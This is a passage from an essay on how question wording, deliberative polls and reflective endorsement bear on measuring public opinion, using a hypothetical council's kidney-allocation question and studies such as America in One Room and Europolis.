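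Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested academics on similar problems and give two reasons to doubt this explanation. First, their participants judged two disasters, one described in terms of lives saved and the other in terms of deaths. If people were reading the numbers as minimums, each wording should have had the same effect whether it came first or second. But answers to the second disaster moved towards the answers that the opposite wording produced when it came first. Second, participants who knew about framing effects presumably knew that the numbers were exact, yet the wording affected their answers about as much as other people's. Mandel's reading is not completely ruled out, since some people may have changed their second answer only to match their first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman accept that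 there may be other rational explanations.

The case against the second premise is stronger for "forbid" and "allow". Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask* quotes Rugg's explanation that "forbid" makes the threat to civil liberties more apparent. *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* describes experiments which suggest instead that people bring similar attitudes to both questions but express them differently when they have to choose between yes and no. A resident who mildly dislikes a speech may answer no both to allowing it and to forbidding it, because a yes to either seems to commit her to more than she feels. If so, both answers reflect her attitude, but neither question's percentage is simply the share of people who are against the speech.

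### How many people change their answers

Another reply is that most respondents would answer the same way under either wording. Most framing experiments cannot show this directly, because each person sees only one version. In the disease problem, let a be the share of people who would choose the certain programme when the question mentions lives saved but the gamble when it mentions deaths. Let b be the share who would do the reverse. The published percentages give only the difference between them:

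a − b = 0.72 − 0.22 = 0.50.

If everyone who changes their choice with the wording changes in the same direction, half of the respondents would change. But as many as 22% could change in the opposite direction to another 72%, and then 94% would change. The gap between the two groups therefore gives only the minimum share of people who change. If some people change their answers at random, as in the repeated kidney surveys, that share would rise without the gap widening.

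A 2016 review by Demaree-Cotton inferred from the average gap between groups that about 80% of people's moral intuitions do not change with the frame, and concluded that intuitions are fairly reliable. McDonald and colleagues object that a difference between groups cannot show how likely a particular person's judgment is to depend on the frame, because some people may be very susceptible and others hardly at all.

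A meta-analysis pooled 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, that compared positive and negative descriptions of a moral choice. When different people saw the different versions, the average effect was d = 0.50, or half a standard deviation between the groups' average judgments. Journals seem to have published small studies more readily when they found large effects. Correcting for this lowered the estimate to 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.28).

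If a yes-or-no question would otherwise split evenly, an effect of 0.50 means roughly 61% say yes under one wording and 39% under the other. An effect of 0.22 means about 55% and 45%. By the same conversion, the original disease result was about 1.2, too large to be a good guide to the usual effect. Even the corrected estimate of 0.22 could matter to the council. If the council's 60% came from the more favourable of two such wordings, the other would have produced about 50%.

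The meta-analysis is weaker evidence about kidney allocation than its size suggests, because about 85% of its between-group results came from the disease problem or close variants of it. Only 25 results came from scenarios with no risk to human life. Effects were somewhat smaller in those scenarios (0.43 against 0.51), though the difference was not statistically significant. The same average may not hold for a question about drinkers and transplants.

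### When both answers are true

The assumption that a question's wording is irrelevant often fails when two versions of the question are only loosely equivalent. Schuman and Presser asked Americans in 1974 whether a person who opposed all churches and religion should be allowed to speak in their town. With the wording "allowed to speak", 65.8% said yes, compared with 71.7% for "allowed the freedom to speak". The decision is the same in both versions, but the second reminds people that refusing would take away someone's freedom.

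Silber and colleagues repeated this experiment with 23,370 people in eleven countries. The extra words raised support in the United States, Canada, Germany, Taiwan and the Netherlands, but not in the other six countries. The researchers found the effect only where freedom was an especially prominent and widely endorsed value. This pattern would be hard to explain if people were responding to the word without regard to its meaning. The wording seems to have brought out a value that respondents already held.

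Changing the order of the questions can do the same. In 1948, 37% of Americans said that the United States should admit communist news reporters. Among people who had first answered a question about whether a communist country should admit American reporters, 73% said so. The earlier question made them notice a principle of equal treatment, and many applied it. It would be odd to dismiss the 73% as a distortion, since people who apply a principle to both sides have arguably thought harder than people who never noticed that it was relevant. (The effect has been less dependable since: only 36% of attempts to repeat it in modern samples gave a significant result in the expected direction.)

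As Zaller and Feldman's model predicts, Helen's answer will depend on which of her two values the wording brings to mind. The council needs to know how she would weigh the two together, and it can't learn that from either answer. So a loose effect doesn't show that she lacks values, only that a single snap answer may leave some of them out.

### What makes the effect go away

Sometimes people only need to see the whole problem to make a better choice. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices at once. One was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000. The other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. The sure gain and the risky loss were chosen together by 73% of people. Combined, these give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite combination gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance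 of losing $750, which is better in every case. When the researchers offered the combined options to another 86 people, all of them chose the better one.

In that case, putting the pieces together also shows which answer to give up, but the disease problem has no such solution. Tversky and Kahneman say that it isn't obvious which preference people should abandon, and that consistency requires them to resolve the conflict but doesn't determine how.

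In *Political Preference Formation* (2004), James Druckman used the disease problem and similar choices to test whether opposing descriptions and discussion reduce the effects of wording. People who read one description and answered alone showed the usual strict effects. The effects shrank greatly or disappeared when people also read the opposite description, or when they talked in small groups whose members had read different ones. Discussion helped less when everyone in the group had read the same description. Druckman and Nelson found a similar pattern for loose frames, using arguments about campaign finance reform. Conversation eliminated the frame's effect only when the participants had conflicting perspectives. For the council, this suggests that who takes part in a discussion matters as well as how long it lasts.

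Thinking harder may, on its own, reduce wording effects much less. Schwitzgebel and Cushman recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 academics from other fields. They told half of each group to reflect, to consider arguments on both sides, and to think about how they would respond to "different ways of describing the case", and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. On the first disaster they saw, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the question mentioned deaths, compared with 32% when it mentioned lives saved. Among the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%. The instruction to reflect did not reduce the effect in either group, and neither did familiarity with framing effects, claimed expertise or a stable prior opinion.

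The order of the cases also affected people's answers, even though the wording stayed the same. Participants judged versions of the trolley problem, a puzzle about whether someone may kill one person to save five. In one version, a person diverts a runaway boxcar onto a track where it kills one person, and in another, a person pushes a hiker into its path. The share of participants who rated the two acts as equally good or bad was 24% when the diversion came first and 45% when it came second. The order affected philosophers as much as everyone else and, if anything, affected ethics specialists more.

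*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found that the order of cases also changed which general principles philosophers endorsed afterwards. The 2015 study did not reproduce this for the principle it was mainly testing. The effect of order on judgments of particular cases has held up better, and Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* describes later studies as confirming it.

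These results do not show that reflection is useless. Participants given the instruction typically spent 77 seconds on the first disaster, compared with 45 seconds for those without it. Those given the instruction were alone, learned nothing new, and had to imagine the opposite description for themselves. Druckman gave people that description, or put them in a room with others who had read it. This difference may explain why his methods worked better, although the two studies also differed in their participants and tasks.

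A smaller gap between groups does not prove that people have found the right answer. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study, people who saw both kinds of wording split more evenly in their second answers, but partly because they carried over their thinking about the first disaster. Their later answers depended on which wording they saw first.

### When to average over wordings

The council could ask half its residents whether drinkers should rank lower and the other half whether other patients should rank higher, then average the results. This makes sense because the questions are equivalent and the council has no reason to prefer either. But the errors cancel only if one wording raises the yes vote by as much as the other lowers it. In the disease problem, the average of 72% and 22% is 47%, but the data don't show that 47% of people would choose the certain programme on reflection.

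Averaging can still be useful when it leaves some error in the level, because a constant error disappears from comparisons between towns or years. If the error is constant, even a single unchanged wording is enough to show a trend. But wording effects can change over time. Smith found that "halting the rising crime rate" always attracted more support for spending than "law enforcement", though its lead shrank after 1994, possibly because crime was falling and more people realised that the phrase was inaccurate.

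An average over loose frames, by contrast, mixes answers to different questions. The average of 62% for "assistance to the poor" and 19% for "welfare" is 40.5%, which is not the share of Americans who hold any particular view. It also depends on how many wordings of each kind the pollster includes. Three wordings like "welfare" and one like "assistance to the poor" would give about 30%, and the opposite mix would give about 51%. A developer who averages over wordings to set a target for a language model faces the same problem, and the model is itself sensitive to wording.

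The council could instead ask the same residents both questions, some weeks apart, and count how many change their answer. It would also need to ask another group the same question twice, because some people will change their answer even when the wording stays the same. If the two groups change their answers at similar rates, averaging the results is reasonable. If many more residents change their answer when the wording switches between addiction and self-inflicted damage, the council should publish the two results separately and then ask people to decide after reading both descriptions.

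## What deliberative polls find, and whom they speak for

The council could bring some residents together for a deliberative poll, rather than only showing residents two descriptions of the question. James Fishkin, a Stanford political scientist who holds the trademark on the name, designed the first one with Robert Luskin and Roger Jowell. It took place in Manchester in April 1994 and covered what Britain should do about crime.

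Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell's *Considered Opinions* describes a deliberative poll held in Manchester. Interviewers questioned a random sample of 869 voters and invited them to attend for a weekend, offering expenses, £50 and a chance to appear on television. The organisers provided a briefing booklet with the main proposals and the arguments for and against them. Of the 869 voters, 301 came. On Saturday they spent four and a half hours in small groups with trained moderators and three hours questioning panels of experts. On Sunday they questioned politicians from the three main parties for two hours, then returned to their groups for another hour. Finally, they filled in the same questionnaire they had completed before the weekend.

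Participants give their final answers on confidential questionnaires. Unlike members of a citizens' jury, they do not vote or try to agree on a recommendation. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, expect this format to reduce the pressure to conform.

*Is Deliberation Neutral?* (Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger, 2010) quotes a 1995 passage in which Fishkin described a deliberative poll as an attempt to estimate "what the public would think, had it a better opportunity" to consider an issue. This claim is conditional, so it does not imply that the public already thinks this, ever will, or would be right to. The "better opportunity" is only a weekend with a briefing, so the answers are considered opinions but may still be far from anyone's idealised preference.

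Suppose the council runs such a poll, and the share who want heavy drinkers to rank lower falls from 60% to 40%. The council now knows what the participants think on Sunday evening. To conclude that the whole town would think the same, it has to assume that residents who stayed at home would have reacted to the weekend as the participants did. To call the new answers better considered, it has to assume that people changed their minds because of facts and arguments, rather than because of the hotel, the other participants' company or the organisers.

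### America in One Room

A poll called America in One Room brought 526 registered voters to Dallas in September 2019, and all but three stayed to the end. They discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13. Before and after the weekend, they rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). A control group of 844 other voters answered essentially the same questions at about the same times, but had no briefing or organised discussions.

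Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarised. To qualify, a proposal had to have at least 15% of Democrats at one end of the scale and at least 15% of Republicans at the other. Most members of each party who took a side also had to be on the same side as those at their party's end. Some of the largest changes were on these proposals:

| Proposal | Party | In favour before | In favour after |
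|---|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership | Democrats | 66% | 88% |
| Give every newborn a government-funded savings bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |
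| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | Republicans | 69% | 48% |

Democrats who turned against the economic proposals worried about the national debt and setting one minimum wage for places with different conditions. Other opinions hardly moved. On taxing capital gains like wages, Democrats' average rating went from 6.35 to 6.49 and Republicans' from 4.61 to 4.58. On a Green New Deal, the parties moved slightly further apart. The control group's answers changed very little over the same period, so the news is unlikely to explain the large shifts.

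The number of the 26 proposals that became less polarised depends on the criterion. The parties' average ratings moved closer on 22. The 2021 paper reports that 19 moved significantly closer, but this includes the trade agreement, where the gap did not shrink significantly and both parties ended up in favour. When the researchers compare participants' movements with the control group's, the number is 20. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) also gives 20, but describes that as the number on which the parties' averages moved significantly closer.

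None of these counts requires the parties to meet in the middle. Republicans' average rating for admitting fewer refugees fell from 7.05 to 4.72, and Democrats' fell from 3.30 to 2.39. The gap narrowed because Republicans moved further in the same direction.

Among participants who had started at 0 or 10, the parties moved closer on all 26 proposals. Some of this movement was inevitable, because a person who starts at 10 can only stay there or come down, and ordinary instability in people's answers would therefore move the group's average towards the middle. But the same applies to people in the control group who started at the ends of the scale, and the participants' averages converged significantly more than theirs on every proposal.

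### Ten months later

In July 2020 the researchers asked the participants and the control group the policy questions again. They combined each person's answers on the 26 polarised proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The participants' scores had moved much of the way back to where they started. Some change since 2019 remained, but the control group's scores had changed similarly.

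Fishkin and colleagues reply that this does not undermine the poll as a form of public consultation. The poll is meant to find out what people conclude when the issue is fresh and they have engaged with the competing arguments. Afterwards, memories fade, people return to their usual company and news sources, and events raise new and perhaps one-sided considerations.

The strength of this reply depends on why people changed back. Suppose Helen says no on Sunday because she has learned how addiction limits a person's control, and says yes in July because she has forgotten it. Her Sunday answer is the better record of her considered opinion, just as a jury's verdict still stands after the jurors forget the evidence. But she may have said no because she liked a recovering alcoholic at her table, and that feeling may have worn off. Or she may have since learned something that the briefing left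 out, which would make her July answer better informed.

The follow-up cannot show which of these happened, because the policy questions recorded people's answers but not their reasons. There is some evidence that participants did not simply stop paying attention. In 2020 they followed the presidential campaign more closely than the control group did, and their knowledge of which party controlled each house of Congress had improved since the weekend. A polarising campaign could have revived their old loyalties, as the researchers suspect, but the same facts would also fit if the weekend's effect had depended on the people in the room.

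The council could give its participants the briefing again after ten months and repeat the question. If their Sunday answers came back, forgetting would be the likely explanation. If not, something other than the briefing had probably sustained those answers. The council could also ask participants which of their two answers they now stand by. That question concerns reflective endorsement and needs no further discussion.

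Even if participants had only forgotten, the reply suits some decisions better than others. A recommendation on this year's budget may need to be sound only this year, but a rule about transplants affects patients for much longer, and the council might have to defend it to participants who no longer agree with it.

### What the discussion adds

The effect of a deliberative poll comes from more than its organised discussions. People start reading and talking about the subject as soon as they accept the invitation, and they carry on talking in corridors and bars. *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, by Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, isolated part of this effect in a 2002 poll around New Haven, Connecticut. The 133 participants discussed how much service the local airport should offer and whether towns should share the tax revenue from new businesses. The researchers randomly assigned half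 of the small groups to discuss the airport first and the other half to discuss revenue sharing first. Everyone answered the questionnaire again after the first session, when each half had discussed only one of the issues.

Discussion clearly shifted opinion on revenue sharing. The researchers used an index running from −1, full support for keeping the revenue local, to 1, full support for voluntary or state-encouraged sharing. People who had just discussed the issue moved from −0.15 to 0.16, while those who had spent the morning discussing the airport barely moved, from −0.07 to −0.09. The airport group reached 0.23 by the end of the weekend, after they had discussed revenue sharing too.

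The airport results were different. Support for expanding the service rather than ending it fell by 0.17 on a similar index among people who had discussed the airport, and by about 0.08 among those who had not. The difference between the two halves could easily be due to chance. Neither half changed much after that, so most of the modest overall shift seems to have come before the discussions, while people were reading the briefing or talking at home.

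Farrar and colleagues suggest that discussion changes opinion more when an issue is unfamiliar. In the year before the poll, the main local newspaper ran 74 articles on expanding the airport and mentioned revenue sharing seven times. Before the discussions, participants correctly answered 39% of the factual questions about the airport and 25% of those about revenue sharing. The poll covered only two issues, so this explanation is a reasonable guess. If it is right, discussion could greatly change opinion on who should get kidneys, since few residents will have read much about how they are allocated. But many residents have known a heavy drinker, and their views on drinking may be as settled as New Haven residents' views on their airport.

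The 2021 paper on America in One Room cites this experiment as evidence that people who only receive information change their opinions little or not at all. The revenue-sharing results support that claim, but the airport results fit it less well. Each session combined small-group discussion with questions to experts, so the experiment cannot show which part changed people's opinions.

Discussion can also make a disagreement more orderly without ending it. Suppose a third of residents rank three policies x, y, z, another third rank them y, z, x, and the rest rank them z, x, y. Two-thirds then prefer x to y, two-thirds prefer y to z, and two-thirds prefer z to x, so every policy loses to another. This cannot happen if the rankings are *single-peaked*, meaning that the policies can be placed along one line, for example from harshest to most lenient, so that each resident likes a policy less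 the further it lies from their favourite in either direction.

Rankings in a large group almost never all fit the same line, so Farrar and colleagues measured the largest share of participants whose rankings did. Over the weekend, that share rose from 52% to 80% on revenue sharing and from 77% to 81% on the airport. If the same happened in the council's town, residents might still disagree about drinkers, but the council would be less likely to find that every option loses a majority vote to some other option.

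### Why people changed their answers

Nobody has a good explanation of why participants' opinions change on average. Sanders (2012), in *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment*, looked for one using Europolis, a poll held near Brussels in 2009. In it, 348 people from across the European Union discussed immigration and climate change. They became more favourable to immigration and more willing to put the climate ahead of economic growth. They also came to feel more European and to think better of the EU, although neither topic was on the agenda.

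Sanders tested five possible explanations for why participants changed their minds. The people who came might have been unusually likely to do so. They might have learned more about politics, had better discussions, moved towards the average opinion of their small group, or found that the briefing, the experts, the politicians or informal conversations clarified their thinking. To test the first explanation, Sanders gave more weight to participants who resembled the control group, which made little difference to the results. For the other four, Sanders estimated 72 effects, four of which were statistically significant. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce an average of 3.6 (72 × 0.05).

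Farrar and colleagues report that in earlier deliberative polls, the people who knew most at the end had usually changed their views most, which suggests that learning caused the changes. Surprisingly, learning explained almost none of the change in views in Europolis.

Arguments may still have influenced participants. Sanders relied mostly on participants' own ratings of the discussions and of what had clarified their thinking, because researchers had analysed the discussions of only 7 of the 25 groups. If one remark from a nurse had persuaded Helen, her score out of ten for the usefulness of "experts" might not reflect it. An argument that pushed people in opposite directions could also have changed many minds without appearing in these estimates, although it would not explain why the average moved.

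The weekend's discussions also don't easily explain the timing of the changes. On a ten-point scale, average support for immigration was 5.47 in April, 5.56 when people arrived, 5.64 when they left and 5.79 in August, so only a quarter of the rise happened during the event. On climate policy, slightly more than half of the rise from April to the end of the event came before anyone arrived, and part of that rise had disappeared by August.

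Sanders suggests that the event as a whole may have influenced everyone. Liberal-minded academics tend to organise deliberative polls, and their outlook might affect participants even if they try hard to be neutral. That could explain why people came to view the EU more favourably without discussing it. But the only other EU-wide poll, in which participants discussed whether Turkey should join, did not have the same effect. Sanders proposes running otherwise identical events with a different ethos, which would test the idea directly.

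### Who came and who stayed at home

In New Haven, only 13% of the people researchers first interviewed attended the deliberative poll. About a third of the participants had been to graduate school, compared with 22% of those who did not come. The Europolis participants were more educated and more interested in politics than the control group, and they were more favourable to immigration before the event.

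Organisers can correct for differences like these by weighting. In Europolis, weighting by education, gender and interest in politics changed the estimated effect on support for immigration only from 0.38 to 0.41 points out of ten. In America in One Room, participants and controls did equally well at the start on five of seven general political knowledge questions. They were also about equally likely to think that people who strongly disagreed with them had good reasons. So it would be wrong to dismiss the participants as unusually open-minded graduates.

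Weighting cannot correct for something nobody has measured, though. As Sanders points out, people willing to spend a weekend discussing politics may also be more open to changing their minds, and no survey of those who stay at home can show how they would have reacted to the discussion.

The council can at least work out how much this matters. Suppose it interviews 1,000 residents and 300 attend. At first, 60% of both attenders and refusers say yes, but after the event only 40% of attenders do. If refusers would have reacted the same way, the town's considered opinion is 40% yes. If they would not have changed, it is (0.3 × 40) + (0.7 × 60), or 54%, which is still a majority. The majority disappears only if the refusers' figure would have fallen by about six points or more. That seems likely when attenders have moved by 20 points, but it would be much less certain if they had moved by eight.

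The 2020 election is another reason to look closely at who attends. A year after America in One Room, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 points among participants and by 3.8 points among controls. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call a civic awakening, in which participants became more engaged and better informed and felt that their opinions were worth hearing. But they estimate that the change in policy views over the weekend raised participants' probability of voting for Biden by only about two percentage points, or six among those whose views were near the middle or slightly to the left.

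They also built a statistical model from the control group's votes and applied it to participants' answers from before the weekend. It predicted most participants' votes well and underestimated support for Biden mainly in that middle group. Part of the 24-point gap between the leads may therefore come from differences that existed before anyone reached Dallas.

A perfect sample of the chosen population can still leave out the people a policy affects most. America in One Room recruited registered voters, so it included no undocumented immigrants, though many participants had undocumented relatives or acquaintances. The council's sample of 100 residents might easily include nobody who needs a kidney.

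### Steering, conformity and status

Organisers choose the proposals people discuss, the arguments in the briefing and the experts who attend. To guard against bias, they ask an advisory committee whose members hold differing views to check the briefing, and they train moderators not to reveal their own opinions. In America in One Room, more than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group.

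That is good evidence that moderators did not push people openly. It is weaker evidence about the briefing, because participants cannot easily notice a missing argument or fact. If the council's briefing reported only the American study of drinkers' transplants, or only the Korean one, residents would get the wrong idea of the evidence even if the report was accurate. A committee whose members knew only the American study would approve a briefing that left out the Korean one without noticing the omission.

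Discussion may also change participants' opinions for bad reasons. They might conform to their group, push each other towards an extreme, or defer to higher-status members. Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions?*, looked for all three effects in 21 deliberative polls. They compared opinions, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, before and after discussion across 2,601 pairings of a small group with an issue.

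Opinions within a group became more alike in about 60% of cases, but the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the opinions are, fell by only 0.013 on average. In the researchers' example, it would fall by slightly more than that if two members of a group of twenty each moved a tenth of the scale towards the middle. Groups moved towards the nearer extreme in only 45% of cases, and more often moved away from it. They moved towards the initial views of their male, better-educated or richer members in 45–49% of cases, depending on which advantage the researchers counted.

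These figures are strong evidence against the idea that small groups routinely distort opinion in these ways. Fishkin and Luskin, two of the paper's authors, helped design the method, but the comparison covers a wide range of polls and the average effects are small. Some groups will still have distorted opinion, since an average near zero can include large movements in opposite directions.

The study also measures how opinions moved, not who talked or why anyone listened. A talkative plumber could dominate his group without the researchers counting it as domination. The measures could also miss an influence on the whole event. If a slanted briefing pushed every group the same way, some groups would move towards an extreme and others away from one, so the average movement towards the extremes could still be near zero.

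### Whether the changes lean one way

Critics on both the right and the left have suspected organisers of using deliberation to get the policies they want. If this suspicion were correct, opinions should move in the same political direction whatever the subject. Gastil and colleagues examined 65 survey statements on which participants in American, British, Australian and Danish deliberative polls had significantly changed their views. The changes tended to favour cooperation across borders, social equality and collective over individual responsibility.

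The researchers present this as a preliminary test. They had data only on statements where opinion had changed, so they could not say how often deliberation leaves opinion unchanged. The pattern was strongest for statements of fact and weaker for statements about what governments should do. Learning could therefore be part of the explanation, and a fair process will move opinion in one direction if the facts support that direction.

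America in One Room supports some of this pattern and contradicts the rest. Participants became more favourable to immigrants, refugees and international agreements, but moved to the right on the economy. Democrats abandoned savings bonds for newborns, a move away from equality and collective provision and one of the largest changes of the weekend. A general bias to the left would not produce that change, though there may still be a bias towards international cooperation.

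For the council, the possible lean towards equality matters most. The patients in North Yorkshire who changed their minds about smokers and heavy drinkers moved in that direction. They may have heard good arguments, for example about how hard it is to quit. But Gastil and colleagues suggest that deliberation itself could also cause such a change. It treats everyone as an equal and asks them to look for the common good, which could bring equality to mind when people answer the final questionnaire. The researchers add that people find it uncomfortable to express some conservative principles, including personal responsibility for misfortune, in a diverse group.

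Martin might well keep quiet about blame if the woman next to him has just described her brother's alcoholism. He can still say yes on the confidential questionnaire, but the others will not have heard his argument, which might have convinced some of them. The North Yorkshire study cannot show how often this happened. It had 60 participants, so each percentage would have a margin of error of up to about 13 points even if the sample were perfectly random.

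The New Haven design could help tell the two explanations apart. The council could have half of its groups discuss transplants on Saturday morning while the other half discuss parking, and then ask everyone about heavy drinkers. If the format itself makes people more egalitarian, those who discussed parking should also become less willing to penalise drinkers. If only the groups that discussed transplants change, the cause is more likely to be something they heard in those discussions. In New Haven, people who discussed the airport in the morning did not change their minds about sharing revenue, so on that issue at least, taking part in a deliberative poll was not enough to change people's views.

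### The people who never deliberated

Suppose the council has done all this well and the result is still 40% yes, while 60% of the town outside the hall still says yes. This is consistent with Fishkin's claim, which is about what residents would think if they had the same opportunity. But most of them have not had it, and they may object when the council gives drinkers equal priority in the town's name.

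Advocates answer that the participants' opinions deserve more weight because they rest on more knowledge. Farrar and colleagues write that such preferences "command respect" far more than those in ordinary polls or elections. The council therefore has reason to take the 40% seriously as advice, and Fishkin and colleagues describe the result as a recommendation. But this does not show that 300 people may decide for everyone else. Nobody elected them, and a resident who voted for a councillor because of a promise about transplants could reasonably complain if the council dropped it because of the poll. Residents might have less reason to complain if the town had agreed beforehand to let a deliberative poll settle the matter, or if the council published the participants' reasons and gave everyone time to answer them.

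Another option is to let far more people deliberate. Fishkin's team uses an online platform that has an automated moderator and has hosted up to 1,000 people in 104 small groups. Larger events need not use a random sample if each group is diverse. The 2021 paper acknowledges that the participants would then not represent the whole population, but expresses the hope that such discussions would make public opinion itself more thoughtful. A council that did this could repeat its ordinary telephone poll a few months later to see whether the 60% had changed.

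## What people endorse after checking their own answers

The council could also read Helen's answer back to her and ask whether she stands by it. That would cost far less than a weekend of briefings. The council would also learn something that a deliberative poll doesn't measure, since a poll on Sunday evening records what she now thinks but not whether she approves of how she came to think it.

### Rawls, Frankfurt and Korsgaard

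In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls starts from "considered judgments", which people make when the usual causes of error are absent. He excludes judgments people make hesitantly, when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. Helen's reply at the stove probably doesn't count, because she had little opportunity to judge well. But a calm, confident yes would count if she had nothing to gain from it, even if she had never examined it or heard the other side. She would examine it later by comparing her judgments with general principles and adjusting either until they fit. Rawls calls this state reflective equilibrium.

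Harry Frankfurt's account, from a 1971 essay on free will, concerns desires about desires. An unwilling addict wants a drug but also wants that desire not to move him, while a willing addict is glad to be moved by it. Suppose Helen says yes because drunks make her angry. On this account, she endorses her answer if she wants her anger to guide it, and she needs no further reason. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is only one more desire, so it is unclear why it should take priority over the others. Frankfurt held that a person can end the series of desires about desires by committing herself decisively to one, but this seemed arbitrary to Watson.

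Christine Korsgaard sets a stricter test in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). When Helen feels inclined to say yes, she has to step back and ask whether the inclination gives her a reason to say it. It does only if she could accept the principle behind it as a law for herself, given the roles and commitments through which she values her life. G. A. Cohen replied that a Mafioso could find his code of honour binding by the same test. Korsgaard answers with a further argument that anyone who values such a role must also value humanity in everyone, and that the Mafioso therefore has a deeper obligation to leave the Mafia.

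These accounts can conflict over a single answer. If Helen says yes calmly and confidently but dislikes the resentment she finds behind her answer, Rawls may count her yes as a considered judgment, while Frankfurt would say she does not identify with it.

Helen has endorsed her "yes" answer only if she has examined it and approved of it. Saying that she *would* endorse it is a prediction, which the council could get wrong. Such predictions are useful because they can cover residents who never check their answers, but the evidence for them has to come from people who have checked theirs.

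A person can be persuaded by a group without endorsing the result. Suppose the people at Helen's table persuaded her. She endorses the result if a nurse there gave her an argument that she still accepts on Tuesday, but not if all she can say by then is that everyone seemed so sure. The council could find out by asking her, alone and some days later, what her reason is and whether it still convinces her.

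### The error Savage thought he had made

Economists have studied endorsement mostly through lotteries, where it is easy to say exactly when two choices conflict. The classic conflict is a puzzle that the French economist Maurice Allais put to Leonard Savage, an American statistician. In the version Savage published, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
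|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2 because gamble 1 has a certain payoff, but prefer gamble 4 to gamble 3, as Savage did at first. Tickets 12–100 pay the same under gambles 1 and 2, and the same under gambles 3 and 4. Savage's axiom, the *sure-thing principle*, says that such tickets should not affect the choice. Without them, gamble 1 is identical to gamble 3 and gamble 2 to gamble 4, so a person who prefers 1 to 2 should also prefer 3 to 4. When Savage saw this, he switched to gamble 3 and said that he had corrected an error.

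Allais thought the original choices were reasonable for a prudent person. Mongin (2019) finds in Allais's work a view of rationality close to reflective endorsement, in which rational people try to fit their choices to general rules they are prepared to answer for. On that view, we can find out whether breaking Savage's axiom is a mistake by letting people reflect and seeing what they do.

In a 1974 experiment that Mongin describes, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky had people choose between Allais-style gambles and then read an argument against their choice. Those who had followed the axiom read an Allais-style argument against it, and those who had broken it read a Savage-style argument for it. When everyone chose again, 17 of the 29 participants chose against the axiom, and few people had changed their minds. The sample was small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40%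 to 75%, but Savage's argument clearly did not persuade everyone.

Slovic and Tversky then reversed the order, asking new participants to rate the two arguments before making any choices. These participants tended to rate Allais's argument higher but then made choices that followed Savage's. If the council had asked them which argument they endorsed, it would have predicted their choices badly. Slovic and Tversky could not reconcile the two experiments and drew no overall conclusion.

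They had designed their study partly to avoid a problem in earlier work by Kenneth MacCrimmon, who found that business people moved towards the axiom when he interviewed them about their choices. An interviewer who thinks he is only clarifying the question may be persuading the person he is interviewing. The council would run the same risk if it sent someone to Helen's door to explain why her answers conflict.

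### Which one people give up

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people which rules they accepted before showing them any conflict. The 110 participants, mostly Ohio State University students, saw six standard rules of rational choice. For each, they chose whether to have the rule applied to a relevant choice or to make that choice themselves, knowing that either decision might determine what they were paid. On average, about 85% wanted the rule. To check that people weren't simply agreeing with whatever they saw, the researchers also offered the opposite of each rule, which only about 10% accepted.

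Participants then made 33 choices between lotteries, including many that the researchers had picked because people tend to break the rules on them. Accepting a rule did not help people to follow it. The rate of rule-breaking was 30% for rules they had accepted and 24% for rules they had declined, a difference that could be due to chance.

Finally, participants saw each conflict on a screen, with the rule next to the choices that broke it. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was. Some results, including those from a later online study of 500 people, were:

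| Rule | Violations | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Kept both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Choose the same way every time | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Ignore irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

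In the remaining cases, people mostly changed their choices but still broke the rule. The percentages are shares of violations, so a person who broke many rules counts many times. "Ignore irrelevant alternatives" means that someone who picks A from A, B and C should also pick A from A and B. Independence is closely related to Savage's axiom.

The result for the rule "choose the same way every time" is directly relevant to unstable survey answers. When people saw that they had answered the same question in two ways, they usually made the answers consistent. Nobody dropped the rule, though people left 13% of these conflicts unresolved. Most people would presumably not defend saying yes in May and no in June if nothing had changed. But this doesn't show which of the two answers Helen would keep.

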